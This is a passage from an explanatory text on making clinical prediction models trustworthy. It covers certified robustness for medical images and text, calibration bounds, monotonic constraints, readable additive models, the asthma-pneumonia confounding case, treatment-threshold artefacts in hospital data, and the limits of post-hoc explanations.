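The change in the last row could be a real sign of disease, such as a tiny bleed in the retina. If the certificate covers it, the model provably cannot change its answer when that sign is the only change in the image. The rotation has no clinical meaning, but it is far outside the certificate. Straight-line distance between pixel values is therefore a poor measure of clinical difference, which it can understate or overstate.

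Some researchers are trying to certify more relevant changes. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* proposes certificates for changes in shape, size and style, and uses text prompts to define the direction of each change. The usefulness of such a certificate depends on how well the prompt describes the change that happens in a clinic.

More noise gives larger certificates but makes the images harder to read. Certifying a distance of 1.52 with σ = 0.25 would require all but about six in ten billion noisy copies to agree. With σ = 1, 94% would be enough, but the noise's standard deviation would be as large as the difference between black and white. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures as correct at a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 3.0, they certified 12%, and the noise required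 reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

### Certified results on medical images

Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the model's answer is right and provably stays the same under any change to the image up to a given size. In *PromptSmooth*, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues measured it for medical vision-language models. They trained a few extra text inputs to help the model cope with noise, rather than retraining the whole model. They used 500 test images per task and 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

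| Task | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Guessing among the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue, nine classes | 76.6% | 74.8% | 11% |
| COVID-19 on chest X-rays, two classes | 53.0% | 52.8% | 50% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays, three classes | 34.6% | 33.4% | 33% |

The result for colon tissue is impressive. On the X-rays, nearly every correct answer has a certificate, but the certificates are almost worthless because the noise has left the model no better than guessing. Even a program that gave every X-ray the same diagnosis would be certified as stable against input changes of any size.

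In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) report better results with a network that also adds noise between its layers. At a distance of 0.5 and σ = 0.25, they certify 61.9% of chest X-rays and 60.5% of skin images, compared with 43.5% and 53.2% for plain smoothing.

These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The proof assumes that if each block can at most double a difference, a stack of blocks can also at most double it, but such limits multiply from one layer to the next. The comparison with plain smoothing also looks wrong. Dhar and colleagues list its certified accuracy on ImageNet as 0% at a distance of 0.5 and σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues reported 49%. They also list 15.7% of chest X-rays as certified by plain smoothing at a distance of 1.0 with the same σ. At the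 usual 99.9% confidence, that would take more than 200,000 noisy copies of each X-ray, all classified the same way.

Noise does the most harm to small structures. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) certified networks that outline organs on chest X-rays. A diffusion model cleaned each noisy copy before the network outlined it. They graded the outlines with the Dice score, which is 0 for no overlap with the correct outline and 1 for a perfect match.

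| Structure | Unaltered X-ray | Certified at 0.17 | Certified at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Collarbones | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

A small lung nodule would probably fare worse than a collarbone, and it matters more to the patient.

### What the certificate leaves out

A smoothing certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same within a certified distance, but it doesn't guarantee that the confidence will. A change within that distance could lower the share of votes for melanoma from 95% to 55%. The label would still be melanoma, but a hospital that refers uncertain cases would handle the patient differently.

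Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to limit this problem. They group a model's answers by stated confidence and calculate an upper bound on the gap between confidence and actual accuracy in each group:

bound = gap on test cases + allowance for sampling error + L × R

R is the size of the change, and L, like the Lipschitz constant, measures how fast the confidence can change. The bound held for 90% to 99% of the groups at R = 0.1 on eight collections of medical images similar to the training data, and less often on three less familiar collections.

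The bound is more of an estimate than a proof, because Fillioux and colleagues approximate L by the slope at the original image, and the slope may be steeper a short distance away. The bound is also loose, differing from the real gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average for two of their networks. If a model states 90% confidence and the bound is 0.4, the model's accuracy could be as low as 50%.

Certificates for text are based on the number of changed words rather than on a measured distance. In *CluCERT* (2025), a certificate of size d guarantees the same answer for any sentence that differs from the original in at most d tokens. But "I can breathe" and "I cannot breathe" differ by one word, so a triage model certified for any one-word change would have to give both patients the same advice. Developers could certify only changes between words with the same meaning, but someone would have to decide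 which words those are, and "maybe" or "really" may be hard to classify.

The computation required is another obstacle. Certification takes thousands of runs per answer, which is practical for a small image classifier, but *SafeMed-R1* describes certifying large vision-language models on realistic medical workloads as an open problem. Even a valid certificate doesn't stop someone from altering the image by more than the certified distance. *Position* (2025) therefore argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

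### Scores that can only rise

A monotonic constraint controls the direction of a change instead of its size. It requires that the predicted risk never falls when one chosen measurement gets worse and everything else stays the same:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ has a worse value of that measurement

In logistic regression, the developer only has to fix the sign of a weight. When building decision trees, the training program rejects any split that would give the worse side a lower number and prevents later splits from undoing this.

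Such a constraint would have prevented one of the errors that Pias and colleagues found, in which the predicted risk of death rose when a patient's movement score improved. It does not limit the size of a jump in the right direction, so the predicted risk could still rise from 0.1 to 0.9 with one extra breath a minute. It also doesn't ensure that the predicted risk responds to a change at all, because a constant prediction satisfies the constraint.

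Many measurements can be either too high or too low. Blood sodium is healthy between 135 and 145 mEq/L and dangerous on either side. Developers can split it into two inputs, the amount below 135 and the amount above 145, and require the model's predicted risk to rise with each. But the healthy range may differ between patients. A rule that higher oxygen saturation is always better, for instance, would be wrong for patients on the second NEWS2 scale who are receiving extra oxygen.

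The sickest patients often get the most care, so their risk can look lower in hospital records than that of less ill patients. Constraining a model to predict higher risk for sicker patients would then make it fit the records less well, even if it made the model safer to use. Developers have to see what the model has learned to notice this conflict.

### The case for a model people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In her view, such explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, expressing doubt that any high-stakes decision requires a black box. It notes that most developers never try to build a readable alternative. Its definition of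 a black box includes secret models as well as complicated ones.

The usual objection is accuracy. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, observe that boosted trees and neural networks are often significantly more accurate than logistic regression or a single decision tree. Their alternative is a generalised additive model, which replaces each weight in logistic regression with a curve:

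log-odds = w₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A developer can plot each curve and show it to a doctor. The curve for temperature can rise at both ends, a shape that a single weight cannot represent.

This form also makes some of the model's sensitivity visible. If a nurse counts 21 breaths instead of 22, the log-odds differ by f(22) − f(21), whatever the patient's other readings. Anyone can read that difference off the chart, as with NEWS2 but not with eCARTv5.

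Readable models have been about as accurate as opaque ones on at least one medical task, predicting deaths among pneumonia patients. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that additive models did about as well on this task as boosted trees and neural networks. eCARTv5 did much better than NEWS2 in the Yale comparison, but NEWS2 has only seven inputs in coarse bands, so its result is weak evidence of how an additive model with all 97 inputs would do. Developers could train such a model on the same records to find out how much of eCARTv5's advantage depends on being unreadable.

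### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a project on pneumonia. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a less accurate model made of readable rules was trained on the same data and learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

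The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk, so patients who had it got aggressive treatment and often went straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) explains that these patients also tended to seek help sooner. The extra care lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

A correct prediction can lead to a harmful decision. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but they receive intensive care and only 8% die, compared with 12% of pneumonia patients without asthma. A model trained on these records correctly predicts an 8% risk for the asthma patients. If the hospital then treats them as low-risk and sends them home, their risk rises to 20% or more.

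More stability would not have helped, because the model could have given the same low risk for every small change in the patient's readings. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem either, because the test patients had received the same extra care as the training patients.

The team chose logistic regression over the neural network. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. The neural network had probably learned it too, but it had no single weight they could change to correct it. Caruana was more worried about other harmful patterns in the network that the rules had not revealed. For instance, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so looked safer than they were.

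The team could correct the model because it was readable, but someone still had to read the rule and find it odd. A doctor who notices that asthma seems protective may still miss a slightly wrong curve for a blood test. The team also couldn't get the corrected weight from the data, which contain few asthma patients who went without the extra care, so it had to rely on medical judgement.

### Jumps where treatment starts

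Lengerich and colleagues looked for such patterns systematically by fitting additive models to records from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and to three sets of intensive care records that together span about three decades at one Boston hospital. They then tested each curve for sudden jumps and for places where risk fell as the measurement got worse.

In the pneumonia data, a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and previous chest pain by more than 30%. Several jumps and turning points were at round numbers:

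- The risk rose sharply once systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg.
- In the intensive care data, the risk jumped at age 80 in all three periods. Earlier jumps at 50, 55 and 60 had become smoother over time.
- The risk began to fall when sodium rose above 150 mEq/L, and patients above 155 died less often than patients at 145.
- In the newest data, creatinine was most dangerous between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and the risk dropped sharply at higher levels.

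Lengerich and colleagues attribute these patterns mainly to treatment rules. In the newest records, doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium, and use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL.

The calculation below uses invented figures to show how a rule can create such a drop. Suppose most doctors start a treatment when creatinine reaches 3.5 mg/dL.

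| | Creatinine 3.4 | Creatinine 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without treatment | 20% | 21% |
| Risk of death with treatment | 12% | 12% |
| Share of patients treated | 10% | 90% |
| Death rate in the records | 19.2% | 12.9% |

The patients at 3.6 are slightly sicker, but fewer of them die. A model trained without data on who received treatment will learn that risk falls at 3.5. The doctors' cut-off then becomes a jump in the model's predicted risk, possibly without anyone knowing. With the 5% measurement noise assumed earlier, a creatinine reading near 3.5 varies by about 0.18, which is enough to move a patient across the jump.

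A hospital that prioritizes patients with high predicted risk would put the patient at 3.4 first. It might even withhold the treatment that made the patient at 3.6 safer. If doctors later lower their cut-off to 3.0, the jump in the old model will no longer match the records, although the biology has not changed.

A monotonic constraint would remove this drop, but it cannot recover the risk patients would have faced without treatment. An additive model lets a doctor see the drop and ask about it. Lengerich and colleagues suggest questioning curves that peak in the middle, since these often reflect treatment, whereas a curve with its lowest point in the middle usually reflects a healthy range.

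Treatment probably explains several of these patterns, but Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies could establish the cause. Many patients with very high creatinine may be on long-term dialysis and fairly stable, unlike patients whose kidneys have just failed. The blood pressure jump may instead come from rounding, since staff often round pressures they read by hand. The dispute over newborns at 1,500 g showed that clusters of round-number readings can look like the effect of a cut-off. Laboratory machines don't usually round creatinine, so rounding is less likely to explain that result.

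### Images and text

Rudin's argument is strongest for patient records, where each input has a meaning on its own. A doctor can judge a curve for age or creatinine. An additive model of an X-ray would have a curve for each of 150,528 input values, and no curve would mean anything alone, because a bright spot matters only in relation to what surrounds it.

Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace opaque ones. One way to do this is to have a network measure features that doctors already use, such as the width of a mole or the number of bleeds in a retina, and combine the measurements with a readable formula. A doctor could check the measurements against the picture. IDx-DR already has separate detectors for different signs of eye disease.

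The network that makes the measurements would still be opaque, and a small change to the image could still alter them. The method would also miss any useful pattern that doctors have not named. No readable model can do the same work as a language model in a free-text conversation with a patient. A hospital could have patients fill in a form and apply a readable triage rule, but this would lose any information the form doesn't cover.

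### Explanations added afterwards

When a readable model isn't available, developers often add an explanation to an opaque one. Some methods list the inputs that most affected a score, or colour the parts of an image that mattered. Others fit a simple model that imitates the opaque one for similar patients.

A readable imitation of an opaque model cannot match it for every patient. If it did, the hospital could use the imitation instead. If the imitation agrees with the model for 95% of patients, the doctor gets an explanation of an answer the model did not give for the other 5%. These may well be the unusual patients for whom an explanation would be most useful.

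A list of important inputs could still reveal some errors. If it showed asthma as a reason for low risk, a doctor might object, as the doctors on the pneumonia project did. However, the list may divide the credit among asthma, inhaler prescriptions and earlier lung tests, so none of them stands out. A coloured image is harder to check because it can show that a network used the right part of the lung without showing whether it read that part correctly.

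Explanations can also be unstable. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adapts the noisy-copies method to certify, pixel by pixel, that a coloured map stays the same under small changes to the image. This gives the doctor a consistent map, but the diagnosis may still be wrong.

The evidence from doctors is discouraging. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, mentioned earlier in connection with the AI Clinician, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses for patients shown on a screen. The computer's recommendations influenced their choices, but adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. There was also no relation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and whether the explanations affected their prescriptions.

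That experiment measured whether explanations influenced doctors, not whether they helped doctors catch errors. An explanation that makes doctors follow good advice more often could also make them follow bad advice more often. To test this directly, researchers could insert known errors into the recommendations and count how many the doctors reject with and without an explanation. Hospitals could run this test on past cases before buying a system with explanations, much as they can test dose limits by entering wrong doses.

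### The same typing error again

Suppose a clerk types a pulse of 59 instead of 95. A readable model correctly calculates a risk from the wrong pulse. If it lists how much each input contributed to the risk, a nurse who reads the list may notice the 59 and remember that the patient's pulse was fast. But this requires someone to check the list, and 59 is easy to miss because it is a plausible pulse.

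A stable model cannot detect the error either. The error would leave its answer unchanged only if the model gave the same answer when the pulse changed by 36 beats a minute in either direction. But then its answer would also stay the same if the patient's pulse really rose from 95 to 131, which is enough for an urgent review under NEWS2.
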